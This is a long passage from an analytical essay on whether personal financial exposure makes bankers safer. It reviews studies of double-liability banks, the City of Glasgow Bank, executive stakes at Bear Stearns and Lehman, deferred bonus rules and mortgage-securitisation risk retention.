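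In 1928, before the Depression, though, single-liability banks had neither more leverage nor less cash than their neighbours. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that the single-liability banks may have already made riskier loans, or that they took bigger gambles to try to recover once the first losses arrived. Either would fit Taleb and Sandis's warning that people take risks where others cannot see them, since depositors could observe leverage and cash but not the quality of each loan. The records are too coarse to separate the two explanations and contain no direct measure of loan quality, so the researchers infer the hidden risk from the bank failures.

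States chose their own liability laws, and those that imposed less liability on shareholders might also have regulated banks more loosely in other ways. Aldunate and colleagues scored each state on its capital and reserve requirements, lending restrictions, quality of supervision and limits on branches, and found no systematic difference between states with strict and lenient liability laws. Controlling for all of these factors at once reduced the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 points. In a separate test, they included only banks too small to qualify for a national charter, whose owners could not easily have switched to a different liability rule, and the gap did not shrink.

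National banks provide another check because they had double liability everywhere, so any difference between national banks in two neighbouring states should reflect the local economy rather than the liability rule. Subtracting that difference raised the estimated effect to about 10 points but made it much less certain. If liability had no effect, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance of a result this large. The study covers thousands of banks but only twelve states, and some unmeasured difference between those states could still explain part of the gap.

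### Depositors with less reason to watch

Double liability made shareholders bear more of a failed bank's losses, which left depositors with less to lose. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, argue that this protection for depositors could cancel the effect of shareholders' greater exposure. Before deposit insurance, depositors who suspected trouble could withdraw their money, so a banker who feared a run had good reason to be careful. Depositors have less reason to withdraw if they expect shareholders to cover part of their losses.

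In an example based on their model, a depositor can withdraw $100 now or leave it in the bank and receive $110 later if the bank survives. A careful bank has a 98% chance of surviving, and a reckless one 85%. If the money is worth nothing to her when the bank fails, her expected payoff from waiting is $107.80 at a careful bank and $93.50 at a reckless one. She should withdraw if she thinks the chance that her bank is reckless is above about 55%.

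Now suppose that shareholders of a failed bank must pay depositors $20 for every $100 deposited. The depositor then expects $108.20 from a careful bank and $96.50 from a reckless one, and she should stay until she is about 70% sure that her bank is reckless. This makes a banker who takes excessive risks less likely to face a run. He ends up safer only if his fear of the extra bill restrains him more than his depositors' greater patience encourages him to take risks, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

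Anderson and colleagues compared New York, where state banks had double liability, with New Jersey, where they had single liability. The researchers used only state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. These banks followed the same capital and reserve rules as national banks. As in the study of neighbouring states, the researchers used national banks to account for differences between the two local economies. They found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the two groups of state banks held between December 1925 and June 1929. If anything, double-liability banks held slightly less of both.

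During the Depression, single-liability banks lost more deposits, by an average of 2.75 percentage points every six months. This difference was about as large as the median bank's whole decline. Single-liability banks in New Jersey also paid higher interest on deposits, which suggests that depositors knew they had less protection and wanted compensation for it.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Neither study found a difference before the Depression in the risks visible on a balance sheet. Anderson and colleagues conclude that double liability may not have made bankers more careful, but they did not measure loan quality, which is where Aldunate and colleagues think the difference lay. New Jersey banks were also in the larger study, where single-liability banks had more distress than their neighbours in all eight pairs, though the estimates for individual pairs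 are rough.

They also interpret the withdrawals differently. Anderson and colleagues think depositors were reacting to their lack of protection, while Aldunate and colleagues think they were leaving banks in worse condition. Both could be true. If double liability prevented failures mainly by keeping depositors calm, the lower failure rate would be poor evidence that exposure makes bankers careful. But records of why banks closed suggest that calmer depositors were not the main reason. Unpaid loans mattered about three times as much as heavy withdrawals in explaining the extra closures under single liability. Runs also tend to close a bank quickly, leaving little time to arrange a sale, yet the difference between single and double liability was greatest for sales.

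Earlier comparisons between states had mixed results. In *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (2013), Mitchener and Richardson studied bank owners' liability before and after the reforms of the 1930s and, according to Koudijs and colleagues, found that banks in single-liability states had more leverage. Benjamin Esty studied 84 banks in three states between 1910 and 1915 and found that the value of single-liability banks' assets was more volatile. But according to Anderson and colleagues, Bodenhorn found that banks increased their leverage after adopting double liability, perhaps because better-protected depositors let them.

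Richard Grossman's results fit the hypothesis least well. Using state-level data from 1892 to 1930, he found that single-liability banks failed more often in normal times but less often in crises, particularly in 1930. This would mean that extra liability did nothing to prevent the rare disasters that most concern Taleb and Sandis, or made them worse. Aldunate and colleagues found that single-liability banks did worse in a crisis. Their result deserves more weight because they followed individual banks, compared neighbouring banks of similar size and covered the crisis until early 1933. But it comes from one crisis, and Tyler Goodspeed's study of the panic of 1837 is one of the few others to find the same.

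### Unlimited liability and the City of Glasgow Bank

For much of the nineteenth century, shareholders in British banks had unlimited liability, so creditors could pursue them for everything they owned. The historian John Turner argues that this made banks take fewer risks, and Aldunate and colleagues cite his evidence that banks with limited liability failed more often. But the best-known failure of the period was of a bank whose shareholders had unlimited liability.

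The City of Glasgow Bank closed in October 1878. Its directors had lent much of its money to a few firms that could not repay, and had published false accounts to hide the losses. By the figures usually cited, the liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock, and only 254 of the 1,819 shareholders remained solvent. Depositors got all their money back. The directors and the manager went to prison.

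Unlimited liability protected the depositors here by making shareholders repay them after the bank failed, but it did not prevent the failure. Most of the shareholders had no say in the lending and had seen only false accounts. Some were trustees who held the stock for other people's benefit, and the courts made them pay out of their own property. The shareholders' exposure could have made the bank safer only if they had known what to ask and had been able to replace the directors.

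The directors' conduct is harder to explain away, because they controlled the bank and were also liable as shareholders. It fits gambling for resurrection. Once the bank had lost more than they could ever repay, admitting the losses would have ruined them immediately, while lending more to the failing firms at least delayed this. Greater liability would have given them even more reason to hide the losses.

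One failure is not enough to show whether British banks were safer under unlimited liability, just as Castelló's execution is not enough to show whether Catalan banks were safer under the threat of execution. The British failure did lead Parliament to make it easier, in 1879, for banks to limit their shareholders' liability, and most large banks soon did so.

### Bankers who guaranteed their own deals

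Part of the trouble in Glasgow was that the penalty fell on people who made no decisions. In the 1920s a Dutch bank, the Nederlandsche Handel-Maatschappij, did almost the opposite. When it underwrote new shares and bonds, meaning it promised to buy any that investors did not, its president, directors and secretary each had to guarantee a small part of the deal with their own money. In 1918 the secretary, whose basic salary was 8,000 guilders, spent 5,000 on a single failed issue.

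Mulder and Koudijs (2024), in *Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 241 issues that the bank led between 1919 and 1930. The personal guarantees rose in steps with the size of the bank's own commitment, so two deals of nearly the same size could carry quite different personal stakes. Just above a step, the average guarantee was about 22,400 guilders and 68% of issues succeeded, compared with about 17,700 guilders and 51% just below it. They estimate that raising a banker's guarantee by 8,000 guilders increased investors' demand for an issue by 23%.

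This is good evidence that the bankers chose or sold their deals better when more of their own money was at risk. It doesn't show that investors were safer, because a banker's guarantee ended once investors had bought the whole issue. He stood to lose if the bonds didn't sell, but not if the issuer defaulted five years later. Mulder and Koudijs also checked whether bankers with larger guarantees had picked less risky firms. Those firms may have been slightly older, but there was no clear difference in their debts or reserves.

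### What has changed since the 1930s

Deposit insurance now protects most ordinary depositors, so they have little reason to watch their bank. This weakens the objection of Anderson and colleagues that double liability makes depositors less watchful, though it would still apply to large depositors and bondholders without insurance. Koudijs and colleagues found an effect of personal liability in 1870s New England, where depositors could lose their money and nobody expected a government rescue. Without those two checks on bankers, personal liability might matter more today, but no historical study can confirm that.

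In a summary also titled *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate points out that banks had fewer owners in the 1920s than they do now, and that managers were usually among the largest. He and his colleagues suspect that double liability worked mainly through those managers. If so, imposing it on the shareholders of a large modern bank would mostly penalize people who own a tiny fraction of it, perhaps through a pension fund, and who, like the Glasgow trustees, have no influence over its loans.

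Aldunate and colleagues therefore favor exposing the people who make the decisions to losses, for instance by holding back part of their pay for years or taking back past bonuses. The form of exposure matters, because shares with limited liability give a manager all of the gain but only part of the loss. Röell (2026) argues that paying bankers in deferred shares increases risk-taking, because managers and shareholders can then profit together at the expense of creditors and taxpayers.

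Nobody knows how large the penalty should be. In *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar 2018), Koudijs called finding the right amount "a tricky problem". The New England results suggest that the penalty would have to vary between bankers, because the same penalty had less effect on a man with a rich wife. It would also have to reach money that a banker had put in someone else's name. In 2009, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, its former chief executive Dick Fuld sold his wife a $13.5 million house in Florida for $100, according to VoxEU. The New England acts of the 1840s and 1850s did not protect gifts from a husband to his wife.

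## Did bank chiefs with fortunes in their own shares run safer banks?

At the end of 2006, James Cayne, chief executive of the investment bank Bear Stearns, held $1,062 million of its shares and options. Richard Fuld's stake in Lehman Brothers was worth $911.5 million. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008 for a small fraction of its former value, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. If a large personal stake makes bankers careful, Cayne and Fuld should have been among the most careful in America.

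### Stakes before the crisis, losses during it

Two chiefs could be exceptions, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 large American banks, all of which had made a profit in 2006. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, they compared what each chief executive had at stake at the end of that year with how the bank did between July 2007 and December 2008.

Their main measure was how many dollars a chief's shares and options would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. The median was about $500,000. They also recorded the percentage of the bank that the chief owned, the ratio of cash bonus to salary, and two measures of how much the chief's options would gain if the share price became more volatile. The median chief's shares and options were worth eight times a year's pay, so the chief could easily lose more than a year's pay if the bank had a bad year.

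Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. After adjusting for the bank's size, its share return in 2006 and the ratio of its book value to its market value, a stake one standard deviation larger (about 4.7 times as large) went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower. Leaving out the investment banks made little difference, so the result was not due to Cayne and Fuld alone. Large cash bonuses and options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear link to losses after the same adjustments.

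However, the percentage of the bank that a chief owned had no clear relation to share returns. A chief's dollar gain is that percentage multiplied by the bank's market value. Since Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for market value in both cases, the two measures should give nearly the same result. Only the dollar gain was statistically significant, which suggests that the finding is sensitive to details such as which other measures of pay are included in the calculation. The evidence that large stakes failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. This evidence also concerns losses to shareholders, who had accepted the risk of a fall in the share price, and is less informative about the danger to depositors or taxpayers.

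To check whether the chiefs had expected to sell before the price fell, Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined the share sales that executives must report. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no sales in 2007 and 2008, apart from shares sold as soon as they had exercised an option. The researchers also found no transactions that would have protected a chief against a fall in the price. The average chief lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median chief lost about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the chiefs took risks they mistakenly thought were good for shareholders and themselves.

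### What they had already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that these losses leave out the money executives had already received. They agree that Cayne and Fuld each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. But between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. The table gives the paper's estimates in millions of January 2009 dollars.

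| | Cayne | Other four at Bear Stearns | Fuld | Other four at Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Share sales, less the cost of shares bought | 289 | 817 | 461 | 389 |
| Value of what was left after the crash | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 1,074 | 523 | 492 |
| Holdings at the start of the period | 360 | 438 | 301 | 300 |
| Net gain | 28 | 636 | 222 | 191 |

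Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. But these executives had been there so long that they could sell a new batch every year, and they sold regularly. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had an incentive to raise short-term results even if this increased the risk of a later disaster, but do not claim that anyone acted on it. Executives who saw no danger would have made the same decisions whatever their incentives.

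Cayne is a poor example of a banker who cashed out in time. He sold only about a third of his shares before 2008 and ended nine years with a net gain of $28 million, much less than his bonuses. Nearly all of the gain at Bear Stearns went to his four colleagues. Fuld, who sold more than half of his shares, did considerably better.

Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, extended the argument to the chiefs of 14 of the largest American financial firms. They describe how a chief could profit from a strategy that loses money. Suppose a trading strategy has six equally likely results each year. Five gain $500 million and the sixth loses $5 billion, so the strategy loses about $417 million a year on average. If investors believe the bad result would lose only $1 billion, they will think the strategy gains $250 million a year on average, and the share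 price will rise. The chief has a five-in-six chance of avoiding the loss in the first year and selling shares at the higher price. This is much like strategy B, the fund manager's choice of steady gains and a rare disaster, except that the chief profits by selling to people who can't see the danger.

Between 2000 and 2008 these chiefs sold shares 2,048 times and bought them on the open market 73 times. After subtracting the cost of exercising options, they made $1,771 million from these trades, and they received another $891 million in salaries and bonuses. Their shares lost $2,013 million in 2008, which left them $649 million ahead. Bhagat and Bolton reason that chiefs who had simply failed to foresee the risk would have lost money along with their shareholders. Because these chiefs came out ahead, Bhagat and Bolton blame the chiefs' incentives.

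That test is too weak to settle the matter. If the count starts in 2004 instead of 2000, the same chiefs have a net loss of $412 million. Fuld's result also depends on the method. Bhagat and Bolton subtract the fall in the value of his shares in 2008 and find that he lost $311 million over the whole period, while Bebchuk and colleagues subtract what he owned at the start and find that he gained $222 million. Bebchuk's method is better for finding out whether Fuld ended up richer, but neither method shows whether he made more by taking risks than he would have made by running a safer bank. At a safer bank, he might have had smaller bonuses and a lower share price until 2006, but then kept the fortune he lost.

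The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz have good evidence that the losses surprised the chiefs, since people who expect a crash don't usually keep hundreds of millions of dollars in shares. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives could make money over a period that ruined their long-term shareholders. An executive can have a bad incentive and be sincerely mistaken, and neither study separates the two.

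Another comparison by Bhagat and Bolton favours the skin-in-the-game hypothesis. At the 14 large firms, the median chief's net share sales from 2000 to 2008 came to 60% of the shares held at the start. The figure was 18% at 49 banks that took government rescue money somewhat later, and 4% at 37 banks that took none. Shareholders did best at the banks that took no rescue money. Chiefs who kept their shares may have been more careful, but the large firms probably also gave their chiefs far more new shares to sell. Bhagat and Bolton sorted the banks partly by how they came through the crisis, so it is hard to treat the share sales as a cause of how the banks fared.

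### How shares can reward a gamble

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 90 to depositors and bondholders, so its shares are worth 10. Its chief can keep the assets safe or take a gamble equally likely to leave them worth 118 or 70.

| | Whole bank | Shareholders | Depositors and bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Gamble succeeds | 118 | 28 | 90 |
| Gamble fails | 70 | 0 | 70 |
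| Gamble, on average | 94 | 14 | 80 |

The gamble loses the bank 6 on average but makes its shares worth 4 more. If it succeeds, shareholders keep the whole gain. If it fails, limited liability caps their loss at 10, and the bank's lenders lose the other 20. A chief who owns 1% of the shares gains 0.04 on average by gambling, and one who owns 10% gains 0.4, so giving the chief more shares increases the reward for taking a gamble that loses the bank money on average.

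This depends on how much the bank has borrowed. If it owed only 60, its shares would be worth 40, and the gamble would leave them worth 58 or 10, an average of 34. Shareholders would then want the safe assets. Real banks are closer to the dangerous case. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, shareholders' tangible capital averaged 6.7% of assets at the end of 2006, less than in the example. Lenders could charge more interest to a bank they expected to gamble, but depositors with government insurance have no reason to demand it.

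A chief with all her savings in the bank's shares might still refuse the gamble, despite its average gain of 40%, because it has an even chance of making them worthless. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that large holdings could make chiefs more conservative for this reason. So we cannot tell from the theory whether a larger shareholding will make a chief more or less cautious. That depends partly on what else the chief owns, and the money that Fuld had already taken out does matter here. He could not lose it in a collapse, so he could better afford to risk the rest.

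### Owner-managers in the 1890s

Double liability would change the choice in the example. Shareholders who had paid in 10 would owe up to another 10 if the bank failed. The gamble would then either bring them 28 or cost them 10 beyond what their shares were worth, an average of 9, so they would prefer the safe assets.

American national banks worked under that rule in the 1890s, without deposit insurance. *Corporate governance and risk management at unprotected banks* (Calomiris and Carlson, 2016) found that, unlike in 2008, banks whose managers owned more of the shares aimed for a lower risk of default. These managers also drew higher salaries, borrowed more from their own banks, and worked under fewer formal controls. Perhaps they particularly wanted to keep their banks because the banks paid them well and lent to them easily.

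The managers had chosen how much to own, so some may have bought more shares because they knew their loans were sound. Koudijs and colleagues' comparison of New England bank presidents is better evidence of cause and effect, because the date of a man's marriage had little to do with his bank. The two studies agree, though, and both concern banks whose owners could lose more than their shares and whose depositors had good reason to watch how the banks were run. The stakes also differed in size. The median chief in 2006 owned 0.4% of the bank's shares, while the New England presidents with recorded holdings had owned 20% on average. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, but the contrast fits the balance-sheet example, in that owning shares seems to restrain a banker more when owners have to pay for more of a failure.

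### Confident people with a great deal to lose

Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that a large stake can lead overconfident chief executives to take more risk, drawing on the work of Malmendier and Tate. Because a chief executive's salary, reputation and future pay already depend on one company, he should normally exercise his options once they are profitable and he is free to do so, and put some of the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chiefs as overconfident if they held such options until they were about to expire. In a 2008 study of mergers, they found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for these chiefs. Investors also liked their deals less, with the share price falling by about 0.9% around the announcement, compared with about 0.1% for other chiefs.

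Malmendier and Tate's explanation differs from the one in the footnote. They argue that overconfidence leads a chief both to hold on to his stock options and to buy other companies. If they are right, requiring a cautious chief to hold more shares would not make him reckless, but a chief's choice to hold a large stake would be weak evidence that he runs the company safely.

The same explanation might account for the results from 2008. Bank chiefs held many options that they could have exercised but had not. Fahlenbrach and Stulz take this as a sign that the chiefs did not expect a crash, but Malmendier and Tate use a similar measure to identify overconfidence. The most optimistic chiefs may have kept the largest stakes and bought the most mortgages, in which case the stakes neither caused the losses nor prevented them.

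Long-Term Capital Management is a stronger test of whether a large enough stake brings caution. John Meriwether, a former bond trader, set up this hedge fund in 1994. Two of his partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund bet mainly that small price differences between similar bonds would shrink. These bets usually earned a small, steady profit, and the fund borrowed heavily to increase it. By the usual account, it began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of capital and more than $120 billion of debt.

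The partners had most of their own wealth in the fund. At the end of 1997 they returned $2.7 billion to outside investors, many of whom wanted to stay, which increased the partners' own share. Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, frightened investors sold risky bonds, and the price differences widened. The fund lost most of its capital within weeks, and the partners lost about $1.9 billion of their own. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought banks together, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion because they feared what a sudden collapse would do to the markets.

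These partners had enough at stake to meet the standard that Taleb and Sandis set for money managers, since a bad event could leave them with a net loss, and one did. Taleb and Sandis mention the fund only in a footnote that attacks people who apply probability theory without being harmed by their mistakes. But this fund's experts were severely harmed when they misjudged how large the loss could be.

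The filter did not work well either. Meriwether opened another fund within about a year, with a similar strategy and less borrowing, and closed it in 2009 after heavy losses in the financial crisis. His case shows that clever people with nearly everything to lose can still endanger others, though it is only one case, and many hedge funds whose managers invest their own savings have never caused trouble.

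### Making bankers into creditors

In the balance-sheet example, a chief who owned some of the bank's debt would bear part of the gamble's cost. If she has 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt, she owns 1% of the whole bank. That stake is worth 1 if she plays safe and 0.94 on average if she gambles, so she has no reason to gamble. With 1% of the shares, even 0.4% of the debt is enough to offset her expected gain on the shares from gambling.

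Economists call this inside debt. It is usually a company pension or postponed salary for which the employer has set no money aside. If the company fails, the executive has to claim the money alongside the other creditors and may get little back.

Companies began to publish details of these promises in early 2007, under new American disclosure rules. Wei and Yermack (2011) found that when a company revealed that its chief had a large pension or large deferred pay, its bonds tended to rise in price and its shares tended to fall. Investors apparently expected such chiefs to take fewer risks, which would help bondholders at the shareholders' expense. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chiefs held more inside debt relative to their shares in 2006 were less likely to default and did better in the crisis.

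This is what the example predicts, and it differs sharply from the results for shares. But a large pension is also a sign of a long career at one company, which cautious people may be more likely to have. Inside debt also gives a banker less reason to be careful if she expects the government to rescue the bank's creditors, because the rescue may protect her pension too.

### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

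A bank can also pay a bonus several years after the banker has earned it, and cancel the unpaid part if her decisions turn out badly. A clawback takes back money she has already received. Both are meant to prevent what happened at Bear Stearns and Lehman, where executives kept bonuses for profits that later disappeared.

Deferring bonuses works only against losses that appear before the waiting period ends. The fund manager in the earlier example expected 3.8 in bonuses from strategy B and 0.3 from the better strategy, A. Suppose each period is a year, her principal holds back every bonus for four years, and any loss cancels all her unpaid bonuses. She can still expect to keep about 3.1 under B, because she usually has many good years before the loss. Under A, where losses are frequent, she can expect to keep only about 0.04, so the rule increases B's relative advantage. Cancelling bonuses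 in proportion to the loss would be fairer to A, but she would never have more than 0.8 in unpaid bonuses to cancel, far less than her 20% share of B's loss, which is 5. Deferring every bonus until the first loss worked in the earlier version of this example because the unpaid bonuses kept growing.

The form of deferred pay also matters. Deferred shares can reward the gamble in the balance-sheet example just as other shares do, and Röell objects to them for this reason. Bhagat and Bolton propose paying all bonuses in shares and options that executives could not sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving office. This would stop a chief from selling before the loss appeared, but it would not stop her from gambling with creditors' money. Bhagat and Bolton accept that their plan would work only if banks also had much more capital.

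Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modelled how banks might respond to compulsory deferral of pay. Shareholders in the model decide how strongly to reward a manager for controlling risk, and a deferral rule changes what that costs them. A moderate delay can make the manager more careful, depending on how good her other job offers are and how quickly bad decisions come to light. A very long delay has the opposite effect, because shareholders then find it cheaper to accept less care.

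Clawbacks can recover money that a banker has already been paid, if she still has it. Their weakness is often the event that triggers them, because managers can avoid it and continue the behaviour that the clawback was meant to discourage. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but they did more to reach their profit targets by other means, such as cutting spending on research.

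### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Britain has some of the most detailed rules, and it relaxed them in October 2025. The most senior bankers used to wait up to eight years to receive the whole of a bonus. The changes described in the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) cut this to four years and let them receive the first part after one year instead of three. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) requires banks to defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so the deferred part of a £1 million bonus falls from £600,000 to £468,000. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the changes became compulsory in January 2026 for banks whose financial year is the calendar year, and banks could also apply some of them to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid.

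The regulators chose a four-year wait after looking at how long bad decisions took to come to light. About 70% of the harmful outcomes in recent years emerged within four years, and fewer than half within three. These percentages do not measure the size of each outcome. If the worst losses take longest to appear, as Taleb and Sandis's argument about hidden tail risk suggests, the four-year rule could miss much more than 30% of the damage. Bear Stearns and Lehman had made their executives wait five years for shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority replies that banks can choose a longer period, must freeze payments to anyone under investigation and can still claw money back.

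At least half of a British banker's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, and regulators now encourage banks to put more of these into the deferred part. They argue that this ties pay more closely to the bank's performance. It does, but the experience of 2008 casts doubt on whether tying pay to the share price makes a bank safer.

The United States has no comparable rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six federal agencies to jointly write one banning bonuses that encouraged staff to take too much risk at financial firms with assets of $1 billion or more. The agencies proposed a version in 2016 but did not finish it. Several of them tried again in May 2024, but ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the proposal could not advance without the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had not joined. The Government Accountability Office, which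 audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the agencies to finish the rule in a report that a member of Congress had requested after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, according to American Banker's *GAO*. Instead, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its support in March 2025, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. By that September the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda, which The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) treated as the end of the rule, at least for now.

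Since December 2023, American law has required companies listed on the main stock exchanges to claw back bonuses they paid executives on the basis of misstated accounts, going back three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule does not apply to a bank that reports its profits correctly and then loses everything, so it would have covered the bonuses at Bear Stearns and Lehman only if those banks had corrected their earlier accounts.

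The SEC has also proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executive pay and how many senior officers the disclosures must cover, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. Bebchuk and colleagues used such disclosures to calculate the bonuses of the top five executives at each bank. The change may make it harder to find out what executives had at stake after the next crisis.

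## Do lenders and fund managers who keep a stake choose better investments?

Cayne and Fuld lost fortunes when their banks collapsed because they still owned shares in them, but a lender that has sold its loans may lose nothing when borrowers stop paying. In securitisation, a lender makes loans, such as mortgages, and passes them to a sponsor, which may belong to the same company. The sponsor pools the loans and sells investors bonds that pay out of the borrowers' repayments. Losses fall first on the riskiest bonds, and reach the safest only after all the riskier ones have lost their entire value. Because the lender earns its fee when it makes the loan, it may care more about how many loans it makes than about whether borrowers repay them.

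It is unclear how much this arrangement contributed to the 2008 crisis, although many people blamed it. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), a review of research on American home loans, calls it "not entirely obvious" that such conflicts of interest should have contributed much. Banks kept or bought much of what the industry produced. At the peak in 2006, they held about half of all financial institutions' exposure to subprime mortgages, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of the G20 Financial Regulatory Reforms on Securitisation* (2025). The economist Paul Willen has argued that financial firms were already too exposed to property, so a rule making them keep more would have been a mistake. Keeping a stake might make each deal safer for its investors but leave the banks more fragile.

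### What the 5% rule requires

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to make sponsors keep at least 5% of the credit risk in the loans they securitise. For commercial mortgages, the rule took effect on 24 December 2016. Many standard home loans are exempt. Deals guaranteed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are also exempt, because the guarantor already bears the risk of default. The European Union and Britain also require 5%, and they require large investors to check that someone has kept it.

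A sponsor can keep a "vertical" stake, which is 5% of every class of bond, or a "horizontal" one, which is the riskiest bonds, up to 5% of the deal's value. American sponsors can also mix the two. The choice matters a great deal for tail risk. Suppose a sponsor can fill a $100 million pool with steady loans, which will lose $2 million, or with fragile ones, which have a one in ten chance of losing $40 million and otherwise lose nothing.

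| Average loss | Steady loans | Fragile loans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | $2 million | $4 million |
| Horizontal stake of $5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Vertical stake of 5% | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |

The horizontal stake gives the sponsor a strong reason to avoid ordinary losses, but the sponsor cannot lose more than $5 million on it however bad the disaster, so it prefers the fragile loans. With the vertical stake it prefers the steady loans, but only by $100,000, and slightly higher fees on the fragile loans would reverse that preference. Investors seem to trust the horizontal stake more, though in this example their trust would be misplaced. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2021) report that commercial mortgage bonds pay less interest over the benchmark rate when the stake consists purely of first-loss bonds.

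### Lenders tied to their own deals

Some lenders had a stake before any law required it. *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (Demiroglu and James, 2012) reports lower default rates on home loans when the lender belonged to the same company as the sponsor or the firm collecting the payments. *Mortgage-Backed Securities* (James, 2010) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered Alt-A loans, whose borrowers often had poor documentation or high debts. Adjusted for observable differences in borrowers and loans, losses by August 2009 were 2.1% of original value for pools whose sponsor had made all the loans and 4.4% for pools whose sponsor had made none. The gap had opened by mid-2006, before house prices collapsed.

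James expected a 5% rule to have a large effect because the sponsors' retained stake was worth 3% of the deal or less. That seems too confident, because researchers could see which companies were related but not who still held the risky bonds. A lender could also have put its better loans into its own deals and sold the worse ones to outside sponsors, which would have helped its own investors without making its lending as a whole any safer. Pools whose sponsor had made only some of the loans lost 4.3%, almost as much as those whose sponsor had made none, although one would expect sponsors to look after pools in which they had a stake. James suggests that when several lenders supply a pool, each may leave the careful checking to the others.

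A stake can also affect what a lender does after a borrower gets into trouble. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, a study of European home loans, found that loans spent 12 fewer months in arrears if the lender had kept a stake, and that those in trouble were 40% more likely to recover. The estimated saving was about €112 per loan per year. The Financial Stability Board is more cautious about the recent record of European home loans, because regulators tightened lending standards in the same period.

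### Buyers who quietly sold their stake

When loans on offices, shops and blocks of flats were packaged into bonds, an outside specialist traditionally bought the riskiest bonds, known as the B-piece. The B-piece averaged 3.4% of the bonds' face value in 234 American deals from 2004 to 2007, according to *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018). The buyer studied the largest loans in detail and could ask the sponsor to remove any it disliked. Because the buyer would take the first losses, other investors relied on it to be careful. But B-piece buyers could resell immediately, and in the years just before the financial crisis they rarely had loans removed.

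Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, found that many B-piece buyers resold their bonds to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and that other investors could not observe these sales. CDOs are funds that buy risky bonds and pay for them by issuing bonds of their own. The more of a B-piece its buyer sold to related CDOs within a year of the deal, the more likely the deal's safer bonds were to default.

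Buyers might have sold fastest when they knew a deal was bad. To account for this, Ashcraft and his co-authors used the fact that some buyers had easier access to CDO funding, which made selling easier regardless of the deal's quality. The result held, and it is some of the best evidence that a stake protects other people, unless the buyers with the easiest access were also the least careful to begin with.

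Furfine found that riskier pools had larger B-pieces before the crisis, presumably because other investors wanted more protection. A researcher who looked only at the size of the stake could therefore wrongly conclude that large stakes make deals dangerous.

### Commercial mortgages before and after the rule

The American rule created a natural experiment because it covered some commercial mortgages but exempted those guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Furfine compared 12,836 loans of the kind the rule covered with 49,319 exempt ones, all securitised between January 2014 and March 2018. He measured how each group changed when the rule took effect, adjusting for the lender, the type and location of the property, the month of the loan and market interest rates.

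Relative to exempt loans, loans under the rule fell by 3.6 percentage points as a share of the property's value. The ratio of the property's income to the loan payments, which averaged about 1.8, rose by 0.26. Both changes gave investors a larger cushion. Borrowers paid for it with interest rates 0.47 percentage points higher, or about $39,000 more a year on a typical loan of $8.35 million.

Nearly all the exempt loans were for flats, while the others also financed hotels, offices and shops, so the two groups could have diverged for reasons unrelated to the rule. But the results were much the same when Furfine compared only loans on flats. Among those, loans shrank relative to property values only where the lender was also the deal's sponsor. The legal duty falls on the sponsor, so this suggests the stake itself had some influence. *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*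 (Sah and Singh, 2025) similarly compared 63,153 loans from 2010 to 2019 and also found a significant effect on lending terms.

It is less certain that the loans turned out better, and Furfine rightly calls the evidence preliminary. By June 2018, loans under the rule were 4.8 percentage points less likely to show signs of trouble than expected from their recorded terms. But only 4.6% of all loans in the sample showed such signs, and most of those were on a watchlist with the borrower still paying. Few loans made under the rule were more than 18 months old.

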